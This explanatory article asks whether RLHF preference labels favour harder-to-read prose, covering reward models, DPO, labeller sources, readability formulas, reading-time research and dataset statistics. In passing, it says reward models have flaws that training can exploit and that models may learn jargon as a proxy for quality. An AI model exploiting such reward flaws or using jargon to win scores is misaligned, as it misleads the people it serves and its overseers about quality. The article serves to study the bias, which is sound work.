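# Do preference labels reward text that is harder to read?

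## What preference labels are and what the claim says

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a person or an AI system judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in large numbers and use them to shape how the models write. The claim is that the labels favour prose that is harder to read, with longer sentences, more technical words and more ideas in each line. If they do, a model trained on them could come to write that way by default, and its users would have to work harder to understand it.

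Reading difficulty here means the effort a given reader needs to understand a text. Readability formulas are designed to estimate this effort from the lengths of sentences and words. Reading difficulty differs from length, since a long answer can be easy to read, and from the difficulty of the subject, since a good writer can explain a hard subject plainly.

### From a pair of answers to a score

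A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. At that stage it continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it to imitate example answers, so that it responds like an assistant. Imitation works less well for qualities like tone or tact, which nobody can define with a single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

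A developer makes a preference label by getting two answers to one prompt, from the same model or two different ones, and having a labeller pick the better one. Researchers call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, in which the user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, dates the information to the model's last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The labeller chose the Ramaphosa answer, which is more up to date but also longer, more cautious and wordier. The label doesn't record which of these qualities led to the choice.

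A chosen answer is not necessarily a good one, since both answers may be wrong. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative.

Some projects collect more than a choice between two answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators graded each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and justified the grade in a sentence or two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers at OpenAI ranked four to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 pairs. The usual training method then uses only which answer won each pair.

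The next step is the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, removing the final layer that would output the next word, and adding a layer that outputs a single number. They fit it to the labels with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

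$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that A would win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

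Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeller chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training changes the scores more, raising B's relative to A's.

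Liu and colleagues point out that the simplest version of this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A feature that helps to predict the winner gets a weight, whether or not any labeller cared about it. In an invented example, labellers see 100 pairs of answers that differ only in their amount of jargon, and they choose the version with more jargon 55 times. The scores that best fit those labels differ by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. The version with more jargon therefore always scores slightly higher, even though hardly any labeller would notice the preference.

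### Training the language model on the score

Once the developer has a reward model, a labeller no longer has to judge every answer. The language model writes answers to a new batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the cycle repeats. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. They then ran the reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so there were no labels at this stage to correct any quirks in the reward model.

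A reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, and training that pursued the score alone could settle on answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The language model's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of training. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from its starting point to increase the score. This setting therefore partly determines how much a slight preference for difficult prose can grow during training.

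Some developers do not train a separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Liu and colleagues derive DPO from the same objective and Bradley–Terry formula. The score is still implicit in DPO, as the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's. Skipping the reward model therefore does not automatically protect against a bias in the labels.

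### Who does the labelling

Preference labels come from very different sources. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) describes who labelled several well-known public datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and less harmful of two replies at each turn, which produced about 169,000 pairs. The labellers for MT-Bench, a much smaller set of about 3,300 pairs, were mostly graduate students with relevant expertise. For UltraFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts.

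HelpSteer3-Preference relied more on specialists. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, and the team discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgments differed strongly.

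This matters to the claim because difficulty depends on the reader. A biochemist may not notice a technical term, while a crowdworker might reject the answer as unhelpful because of it, or might take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Their labels may therefore differ in whether they favor text that is harder to read.

AI judges are language models prompted to say which of two answers is better. Lambert puts the cost of an AI label at less than a cent, and that of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. In an early large-scale use, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels with the choices of a model that compared two answers using a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This matters for reading difficulty because random errors mostly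 cancel out over thousands of labels, but if an AI judge favors dense prose, more labels from it will only record that bias more precisely. Outsiders don't know how the companies behind the latest models divide the labeling between people and AI.

An AI judge also differs from a reward model, although both can stand in for human judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by their output. A reward model gives a single answer a numerical score, while an AI judge chooses between two answers. Either could favour difficult prose without the other doing so.

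Whoever the labellers are, the developer's instructions may well ask for plain writing. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. Its list of helpful behaviours starts with "Writing in clear language" and also includes avoiding overly long or rambling answers. The claim is about what labellers reward in practice, perhaps against their instructions, so it could be true even if nobody asked for difficult prose.

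### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need judgements of quality. Lambert's example is a request for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the checker usually runs the model's code on known inputs and checks the outputs. Researchers call such rewards verifiable.

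*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a checking program is attractive in practice because it is fast, nearly free to run and perfectly consistent, whereas a learned reward model has flaws that training can exploit. But a checking program only works when the task has a checkable answer, and most open-ended requests don't have one. Lambert contrasts the prime-number question with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where someone or something has to judge clarity and completeness.

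When training checks only the final answer, a clear derivation that ends in 77 and a barely legible one that ends in 77 earn the same reward. This reward has no built-in preference or penalty for text that is hard to read, so training for correct answers remains a possible rival explanation for dense AI prose.

The two kinds of training overlap. Some developers build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Others have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria for the particular prompt, which can include clarity. Reasoning models are trained heavily on verifiable rewards, but they usually get plenty of preference training too. If a finished model's prose is dense, it is hard to tell from the prose alone which stage made it so.

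### The claim in five links

It is better to treat "preference labels reward text that is harder to read" as five separate claims, because each can be false while others are true.

1. **Chosen answers are harder to read.** This concerns averages in existing datasets, and anyone with the data can check it by measuring the chosen and rejected answer in each pair.
2. **Difficulty itself causes the preference.** Averages can't settle this. It takes a comparison between two versions of an answer that differ in difficulty and in as little else as possible.
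3. **Reward models learn it.** A reward model gives a higher score to the harder version of an answer even though the content has stayed the same.
4. **Training amplifies it.** The language model comes out of training with harder prose than it went in with, and with a stronger habit than the slight lean in the labels would suggest.
5. **Readers understand less as a result.** The harder prose costs the people who actually use it some comprehension. This would fail if, say, the users were experts who read the technical terms without trouble.

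The first of these can be true when the second is false. For example, suppose someone asks why their homemade bread comes out dense.

Answer A: "It didn't rise for long enough. Next time leave the dough somewhere warm for a bit longer."

Answer B: "Insufficient fermentation is the probable cause: carbon dioxide production was inadequate to expand the gluten network. Permit the dough to double in volume, approximately 90 minutes at 24 °C, and verify readiness by depressing the surface, which should recover slowly."

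A labeller chooses B. It is plainly the harder text, so this pair counts as evidence that chosen answers are harder to read. But the labeller bakes, and chose B because it gives a time, a temperature and a test for readiness, none of which A has. Now give the same labeller a third version:

"Your dough probably needed more time. Yeast makes gas, which stretches the dough and makes it light. The dough should double in size, which takes about 90 minutes at 24 °C. It's ready when a dent made with your finger fills in slowly."

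If a labeller prefers text B to an easier text A, but would prefer an easier version of B with the same content to B itself, then B's difficulty didn't help it beat A and if anything counted against it. In a dataset of a thousand such pairs, the harder text could win every time even though the labellers dislike hard text.

The third version is roughly what researchers call a counterfactual rewrite, an answer changed in one property with the rest held as constant as possible. Bharadwaj and colleagues build their tests from these rewrites because a simple correlation can mix the effects of several features.

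If a reward model trains only on pairs like A and B in the bread example, thoroughness and difficulty always rise together in its data, so a score based on either would fit the labels equally well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes how this can happen with jargon, which a model may use as a proxy for quality if preferred answers tend to contain it. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that the labels don't fully determine the reward outside the range of the data. A reward model can therefore learn to reward difficulty even if no labeller preferred it.

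The opposite error is also possible. Labellers might prefer difficult prose, while the more knowledgeable models in the dataset happen to write more plainly. Chosen answers would then be easier to read on average, and the preference would stay hidden until someone tested for it with rewrites.

The remedy depends on the cause. If a reward model has picked up a coincidental link between difficulty and preference, a developer can add pairs in which the plain version of an answer beats the dense version. If the labellers themselves prefer harder text, more of the same labels will only train the model to match that preference more closely, so the developer has to change the instructions or the labellers.

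## What makes a text hard to read, and how it is measured

Reading difficulty is easy to confuse with length, jargon, subject difficulty and information density because hard texts often have all four, but each can vary on its own.

A text can get longer without getting harder to read. For example, a writer could follow "Ice floats because it is lighter than the same amount of water" by adding that ice cubes therefore bob at the top of a glass, and that ponds freeze from the top down. In practice, length and difficulty often change together. To illustrate their test for length bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a ten-word sentence about exercise into a single 41-word sentence with phrases like "muscular fortification". Someone who rejects the long version may dislike its length, its difficulty or both.

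Jargon, as in "Ice floats because its density is lower than that of the liquid phase", slows only readers who don't know the words. A text can also be very hard to read without jargon. For example, "The ice the boat the wind pushed hit broke" is grammatical English, and it means that the wind pushed the boat, the boat hit the ice, and the ice broke.

Special relativity is a hard subject, but "However fast you chase a beam of light, it pulls away from you at the same speed" is an easy sentence. Contracts often use hard sentences to say simple things. For example, "Failure to effect timely remittance shall occasion forfeiture of the deposit" means that you lose your deposit if you pay late.

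Information density is the amount of information per word. "Bus 12 leaves stop C at 8:10, 8:40 and 9:05" is very dense but easy to read. "It isn't true that nobody failed to turn up" means only that somebody didn't come, yet most people have to read it twice. Density makes a text hard to read mainly when the writer achieves it by leaving out the words that show how the parts of a sentence fit together.

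### The two Flesch formulas

The most familiar measures of reading difficulty ignore meaning altogether. Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease formula in 1948. It needs only two averages:

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means an easier text. Hauptvogel and colleagues, who applied the formula to preference data, give the maximum as 121.22, which a text reaches only if every sentence is a single one-syllable word. Most texts score between 0 and 100, but there is no minimum.

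The Flesch-Kincaid grade, from 1975, turns the same two averages into a US school grade, so here a higher number means a harder text:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of jargon shows how the formulas work. The plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." It has 9 words and 15 syllables. In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" by way of "systolic/diastolic regulation", and it also "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". That sentence has 16 words and 53 syllables. The Reading Ease scores are:

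$$\text{Plain: } 206.835 - 1.015 \times 9 - 84.6 \times \tfrac{15}{9} = 56.7$$

$$\text{Jargon: } 206.835 - 1.015 \times 16 - 84.6 \times \tfrac{53}{16} = -89.6$$

The grade levels are 7.6 and 29.7, and the second is nearly 18 years past the end of American high school. Longer words account for 139 of the 146 points between the two Reading Ease scores, and the longer sentence accounts for the other 7.

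The exact score depends on how a program counts words and syllables. If it treats "systolic/diastolic" as one word, the jargon version's score falls to about −107. If it counts two words but gives "BMI" one syllable, the score rises to about −79. Such differences affect the score less in a long text, but chatbot answers are often short.

The numbers in the formulas come from fitting them to reading test results. According to *Surprisal Takes It All* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), Reading Ease is based on school reading exercises, and the 1975 grade is the level at which half of the people tested could fill in at least 35% of the words missing from a passage. Flesch wrote that children's test answers were not the best standard for general readability, and that he would have preferred data on how easily adults read, which nobody had collected.

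Counting syllables works as well as it does because common words tend to be short, so a word's length indicates its rarity. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) treats the syllable count in Flesch-Kincaid as a measure of rarity and finds that, with sentence length fixed, one grade higher corresponds to words that are about 15% rarer. A child's vocabulary extends into rarer words by close to that much in a year, so the grade scale makes some sense as a vocabulary scale. The sentence-length term fits less well, because if the effort of reading a sentence were just the summed rarity of its words, sentence length should count roughly four to eight times as much as it does in the grade formulas.

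### Where the formulas go wrong

The formulas give the same score to a sentence and to the same words in random order. They also have no information about which words a reader knows. Some invented sentences show how far off the scores can be:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow my grandmother is visiting the elephants. | 7 | 15 | 18 | 12.4 |
| Luff up, then ease the vang. | 6 | 6 | 116 | −1.5 |
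| The ice the boat the wind pushed hit broke. | 9 | 9 | 113 | −0.3 |
| The task queue lock check fails on cold start. | 9 | 9 | 113 | −0.3 |
| The check that tells us whether the task queue is locked fails when the program has only just started. | 19 | 23 | 85 | 6.1 |

The sentence about the elephants scores at the level of text for the end of high school, although a small child understands it. The sailing instruction scores below first-grade level, but only someone who sails will know that it means steering closer to the wind and then loosening the rope that holds down the boom. The last two rows matter most for AI prose. The short version packs four nouns together, so the reader has to work out how they relate. The long version states how they relate, yet it scores 28 points lower.

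Familiar long words also distort the scores of ordinary prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues use a ten-word sentence about exercise as the plain version in their length example, and it scores about −6. Replacing "cardiovascular" with "heart" would raise the score to 36.

Explanations can also make a text score as harder to read. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe a research summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The summary uses the long medical name, but it also explains that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease" and why the scientists wanted a new test. Formulas based on word and sentence length don't count these explanations in the text's favor.

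Lists and code in chatbot answers can lower readability scores. A program that uses full stops to find the ends of sentences counts a list of five six-word items without full stops as one 30-word sentence, and scores it about 24 points lower than the same list with full stops. A function name like get_user_account_balance may count as one seven-syllable word, which lowers the score of a ten-word sentence by about 51 points more than a one-syllable word would.

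Researchers can avoid much of this by cleaning the text first. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) removed code blocks, replaced each piece of code within a sentence with a single placeholder word, and didn't let sentences run from one list item into the next. A Flesch score for chatbot answers means little unless you know whether the researchers cleaned the text in a similar way.

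### What slows a reader down

Psychologists who study reading instead time people as they read, or track their eyes, to find the features of a sentence that slow them down. Clark and colleagues counted a set of these features in the output of current models. Many of the models use several of these features more than human writers do.

The best-established feature is how predictable each word is. After "She put the letter in the", most readers will take in "envelope" faster than "kiln", although "kiln" is shorter. Researchers usually measure this with surprisal:

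$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word that a language model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10 bits. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed several sets of human reading data and found that reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability. The review *Prediction in reading* explains that a drop in probability from 1 to 0.5 therefore slows a reader as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.05. Differences in probability affect reading time even among unlikely words, so a writer who keeps choosing the slightly odder phrase will slow readers down each time.

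These probabilities come from a language model and can differ from a reader's expectations. A model trained on medical papers may assign a high probability to "homeostasis" after "hemodynamic", a word most people would not expect there. Clark and colleagues used two simpler measures based on counts from human writing. The first is the rate of unattested pairs, which are adjacent words that never occur together in a large sample of human text. The second is perplexity, which expresses the average unpredictability of the words as a number of equally likely choices. They calculated it with a model that predicts each word from the two before it.

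Another feature is dependency length, the distance between words that belong together grammatically, such as a subject and its verb. One of the AI sentences Clark and colleagues collected starts with "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding'" before reaching its verb, "teaches". The reader has to keep the guitar in mind for eight words before learning what it does. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* reports an experiment in which people read more slowly when the linked words were further apart, even when the verb was highly predictable. Longer sentences allow longer distances, so Clark and colleagues compared sentences of similar length.

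Object relative clauses are one construction that makes the reader hold on to a word. *Processing Chinese Relative Clauses* gives an English pair. In "The man who talked to the woman was a doctor", the man does the talking, and the words come in the usual order. In "The man who the woman talked to was a doctor", he is the object of "talked to", so the reader meets him first and finds out his role later. Object relatives are harder to read, but psychologists disagree about why, as *Comprehension and Eye Movements in the Processing of Subject- and Object-Relative Clauses* explains. If the cause is memory, readers should slow down at the verb, where they have to connect everything. If the cause is that object relatives are rare and so unexpected, readers should slow down earlier, at the second noun.

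The size of the effect varies a lot. In a German experiment in *The Frequency of Rapid Pupil Dilations as a Measure of Linguistic Processing*, readers answered 92.3% of questions correctly after subject relatives but only 63.8% after object relatives. Those sentences were unusually easy to misread, because readers could tell the two kinds apart only by the verb form, *hat* or *haben*. *Interference of Implicit Causality in Relative Clause Processing* (2025) found only moderate evidence that people read subject relatives faster.

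English writers can often leave out the "that" in an object relative, turning "the house that the builders finished" into "the house the builders finished". This removes the word that marks the start of the clause and puts two noun phrases side by side, so Clark and colleagues count the two forms separately. But many clauses without "that" are easy to read, such as the everyday phrase "the job you hate" in one of their AI examples. *Person Features and Lexical Restrictions in Italian Clefts* describes experiments in which people read the verb of an object relative faster when the clause's subject was a pronoun, like "you" in that phrase. A high count of these clauses in chatty text is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

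A noun stack is a run of nouns in which the earlier ones modify the later ones. Clark and colleagues count stacks of three or more, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator". A stack omits the words that would show how its nouns relate, so the reader has to work out how to group them. Three nouns allow two groupings, four allow five, and five allow fourteen. Usually only one makes sense, but readers have to find it and may try a wrong one first. The classic newspaper example is "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which is meant to say that a squad helps the victim of a dog bite but can be read as saying that it helps a dog bite someone.

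Writers can also turn a noun into a verb, as one model did with "calendar it". The reader has to notice that "calendar" is a verb here, then guess what one does with a calendar. The phrase is shorter than "put it in your calendar" but takes more work to read. Familiarity again makes a big difference. Clark and colleagues' examples also include "mirrors" and "masking", which most readers know as verbs and probably read without noticing.

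The last feature on their list is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". Readers use whether something is alive to work out who is doing what, so a mismatch can make them reconsider. They also have to work out what the metaphor means, which the writer could have said literally in a few more words.

### How well the measures match real readers

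Several recent studies compared readability measures with people's judgments of texts. Cachola and colleagues used 60 summaries of scientific papers that readers had rated for ease. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, the most popular measure in the research on plain-language summaries that they surveyed, had a correlation of only 0.16 with the readers' ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Flesch Reading Ease reached 0.29. The best formula, Dale-Chall, reached 0.37, perhaps because it checks words against a list of familiar ones instead of counting syllables. Ratings of the same summaries by five language models matched the readers' ratings better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56.

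The formulas did better in *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), which covers five datasets with texts from school science to literature. Flesch Reading Ease had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 with the difficulty labels, ignoring the sign. A count of difficult words did slightly better overall than any formula. A language model given the same instructions as the human annotators did better still, at 0.49 to 0.73.

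People asked how readable a text is judge more than its prose. Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons annotators gave for their readability labels on 90 explanations, and wording came up most often. But annotators also often justified a high-school or graduate label by when students learn the topic, and an elementary label by the use of examples and analogies. A measure can therefore agree with such labels partly because it responds to how advanced the subject is.

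The agreement between readability measures and human ratings is much weaker when people rate different simplifications of similar material. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, computed 1,066 linguistic features and eight formulas for 600 simplified sentences, each rated by 15 crowdworkers. The strongest correlation between any measure and rated simplicity was about 0.2.

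Gruteke Klein and colleagues tracked the eyes of 638 native and non-native English speakers instead of asking for ratings. They used 162 paragraphs from Guardian articles, each in its original form and in a version simplified by an editor. Different people read the two versions. The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. They then checked whether the paragraphs and sentences whose readability scores changed most between versions also showed the largest changes in reading.

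Most measures did poorly on this test. Correlations for the traditional formulas were low and often not statistically significant. The best of these formulas were Dale-Chall and Coleman-Liau, which uses letters instead of syllables. Two commercial systems used in education did especially badly. Asking language models from 2025, such as GPT-5, for a school grade didn't work well either. Surprisal was the best measure overall, and average word length and word frequency did at least as well as the best readability scores in most comparisons.

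Measures of idea density and of the distance between linked words, both of which Clark and colleagues count, mostly had no significant relation to the change in reading. This doesn't refute the experiments on distance, which use sentences designed to make it matter, whereas editors simplifying news stories may seldom change it enough for an effect to show. Still, a greater distance between linked words in ordinary prose may not slow readers noticeably, and the evidence that unpredictable wording slows them is stronger.

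Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, tested wording more directly by making texts harder on purpose. One model wrote short stories while a second predicted how long readers would look at each word. The researchers used these predictions to steer the first model towards wording that should take more or less time to read. Then 24 people read the stories while an eye tracker recorded them. Both native and non-native speakers spent longer on the words in the versions meant to be slow, and the effect was larger for non-native speakers. The harder stories tended to have longer and rarer words but shorter sentences, so a measure based only on average sentence length could rate them as easier.

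All this limits what a difference in Flesch scores between chosen and rejected answers can show. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the formulas matched reading behaviour better when they compared unrelated texts than when they compared two versions of the same text. They think this suggests that the scores partly reflect the topic. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, so comparing them is more like comparing two versions of one text, where the formulas do worse. A large dataset averages out random errors in the scores, but not consistent ones. For example, if labellers tend to choose answers with more lists, and the program reads each list as one long sentence, the chosen answers will look harder to read even if their wording is no harder.

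## Whether the preferred answers are harder to read

In all four preference datasets that Hauptvogel and colleagues measured in 2024, the chosen answers were on average slightly harder to read than the rejected ones. They found this while looking for simple rules to guess which of two answers a labeller would prefer, so that developers could add cheap, approximate labels to a small dataset. They considered Flesch Reading Ease along with length, variety of vocabulary, emotional tone and how many numbers an answer contained.

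People labelled two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and MT-Bench. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 rated the answers. In one version, the winners are chosen by GPT-4's overall scores. The other uses the average of GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, because researchers at the company Argilla found the overall scores inconsistent. Both versions use the same collection of answers, so the four datasets provide about three independent pieces of evidence.

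| Dataset | Labelled by | t for Reading Ease | p | Harder answer chosen | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | −4.15 | < 0.01 | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | −1.96 | 0.05 | 60.5% | 70.0% |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | −1.60 | 0.11 | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback, average rating | GPT-4 | −4.11 | < 0.01 | 57.8% | 67.4% |

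### How small the difference is

The t value is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. It is negative here because the chosen answers had lower Reading Ease scores, which means they were harder to read. The gaps in HH-RLHF and the average-rating version of UltraFeedback are very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in MT-Bench is borderline significant, and the gap in the overall-score version of UltraFeedback is not significant.

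With thousands of answers, even a tiny difference produces a large t value. To get the size of the difference itself, measured in standard deviations of the scores, one can undo the effect of the sample size:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues analysed 14,472 pairs from HH-RLHF, and using that value for $n$ gives a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations. The other three datasets give gaps between 0.03 and 0.09. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the chosen answers would be 0.7 to 1.9 points harder to read on average, a difference too small for any reader to notice.

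The t-test also treated the chosen and rejected answers as two unrelated groups, although they come in pairs. This doesn't bias the gap, because every prompt puts one answer in each group, so both have the same mix of subjects. But it makes the test less sensitive, because differences in difficulty between prompts count as noise. A gap between the averages could also arise either because the chosen answer is slightly harder to read in most pairs or because it is much harder in a few, such as those where a labeller rejected "Sorry, I can't help with that" in favour of a full paragraph.

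The percentages in the table come from a rule that Hauptvogel and colleagues applied to each pair of answers. The rule picks the harder answer, and abstains if the scores are equal or fall outside the range where the link with preference had looked strongest. In HH-RLHF, it made a choice in about 745 of every 1,000 pairs, agreeing with the labeller in 393 and disagreeing in 352. The dataset has enough pairs that this lean is clearly not chance, but it is slight. A win rate of 52.7% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of 0.11, about half the difference for a 55% win rate. The true win rate may be a little lower, since the researchers chose the rule's cut-offs using the same pairs on which they measured its accuracy.

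The 52.7% figure is less trivial than it looks because HH-RLHF labels are hard to predict from anything, and a weak predictor can still be one of the more useful features a reward model has. When Hauptvogel and colleagues trained a reward model on the full text of those pairs, it scored only about 60% on pairs it had not seen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) studied four other features in the same dataset, including length and signs of refusal, and also found that each had only a weak effect by itself.

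The preference for harder text is larger in MT-Bench, where people chose the harder-to-read answer in 60.5% of decided pairs. The margin of error is around four points either way because there are only about 620 such pairs. The answers came from six models of very unequal ability, including GPT-4. If the stronger models also wrote longer sentences and used more technical words, people who simply preferred the better model would have chosen harder text most of the time.

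### How much of it is length

Longer answers won more often in all four datasets. If longer answers tend to be harder to read, a preference for length will look like a preference for difficulty.

Suppose that labellers respond only to length and choose the longer answer in a share $a$ of pairs. Suppose also that the longer answer is the harder one in a share $q$ of pairs, and that this has no bearing on which answer wins. The harder answer then wins in a share

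$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

of pairs, although nobody cares about difficulty. In MT-Bench, $a$ is about 0.70. If the longer answer was also the harder one in 76% of pairs, the formula gives 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% that Hauptvogel and colleagues found. For the average-rating version of UltraFeedback, $q$ would have to be 72%. Those are believable figures, although the researchers don't report how often the longer answer was in fact the harder one. The overall-score version would need 88%, which is more of a stretch.

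Length explains the HH-RLHF result less well. The harder answer won slightly more often than the longer one (52.7% against 52.4%), so even if the longer answer were always the harder one, length would leave a little unexplained. That difference is well within chance, and the two rules left different pairs undecided. Still, length could account for the whole preference for harder answers only if the longer answer were nearly always the harder one.

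Hauptvogel and colleagues also combined all their rules into a single predictor. It matched 67.8% of the labels in MT-Bench and 66.0% in the average-rating version of UltraFeedback, no better than the length rule alone. The combination should have done better if reading ease added much information beyond length. This is weak evidence, because the software may have weighted the rules badly.

In their figures, the chosen answers in all four datasets had a lower ratio of different words to total words. This ratio falls as any text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur, so labellers who chose answers only for being longer would produce the same result. The lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that labellers like a plainer, more repetitive vocabulary, which would be nearly the opposite of what the Flesch scores suggest.

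Some of the measured difficulty may also come from formatting rather than wording. Chosen answers contained more numbers on average in every dataset, although the difference in HH-RLHF could be chance. In the average-rating version of UltraFeedback, picking the answer with more numbers matched the label 71.7% of the time, more often than picking the longer answer did. Many of those numbers probably come from numbered lists, and the method description includes no step for removing lists or code before scoring.

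Content can also make the better answer harder to read, as in the bread example, even when the answers are matched for length. If someone with a stomach ulcer asks which painkillers to avoid, even a short, correct answer has to name ibuprofen, naproxen and other nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, and those long names lower its Reading Ease score.

### When raters score complexity directly

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human ratings, which avoid the quirks of readability formulas. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity means roughly how much expertise an answer displays, from language a child could follow to a specialist's vocabulary, so it mixes reading difficulty with depth of content.

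*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compares its dataset with the earlier HelpSteer. The correlation between complexity and helpfulness fell from 0.24 in HelpSteer to 0.18 in HelpSteer2. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in helpfulness that goes along with complexity, fell from 5.6% to 3.3%. For correctness, the share in HelpSteer2 is 89%. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

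Wang and colleagues take the lower figures to mean that complexity and verbosity now influenced the raters less. They welcome this because a reward model trained on the ratings should be less likely to reward either. One person rated each answer in HelpSteer, while at least three did in HelpSteer2, each rating both answers to a prompt one after the other. The team also discarded about half of all the HelpSteer2 annotations in quality checks. But the prompts and answers changed too. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks, often with a long document attached, and all its answers came from one model. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its answers came from many models and a few human writers. The complexity scores also varied less in HelpSteer2, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

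These correlations pool answers to thousands of prompts, and the subject of a prompt affects how complex its answers are. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models compare answers across prompts, splits the variation in each rating into a part between prompts and a part between answers to the same prompt. In HelpSteer2's training data, 64% of the variation in complexity was between prompts, compared with 2% for helpfulness. Questions about tax law get complex answers and questions about party games get simple ones, but both get a mix of helpful and unhelpful answers.

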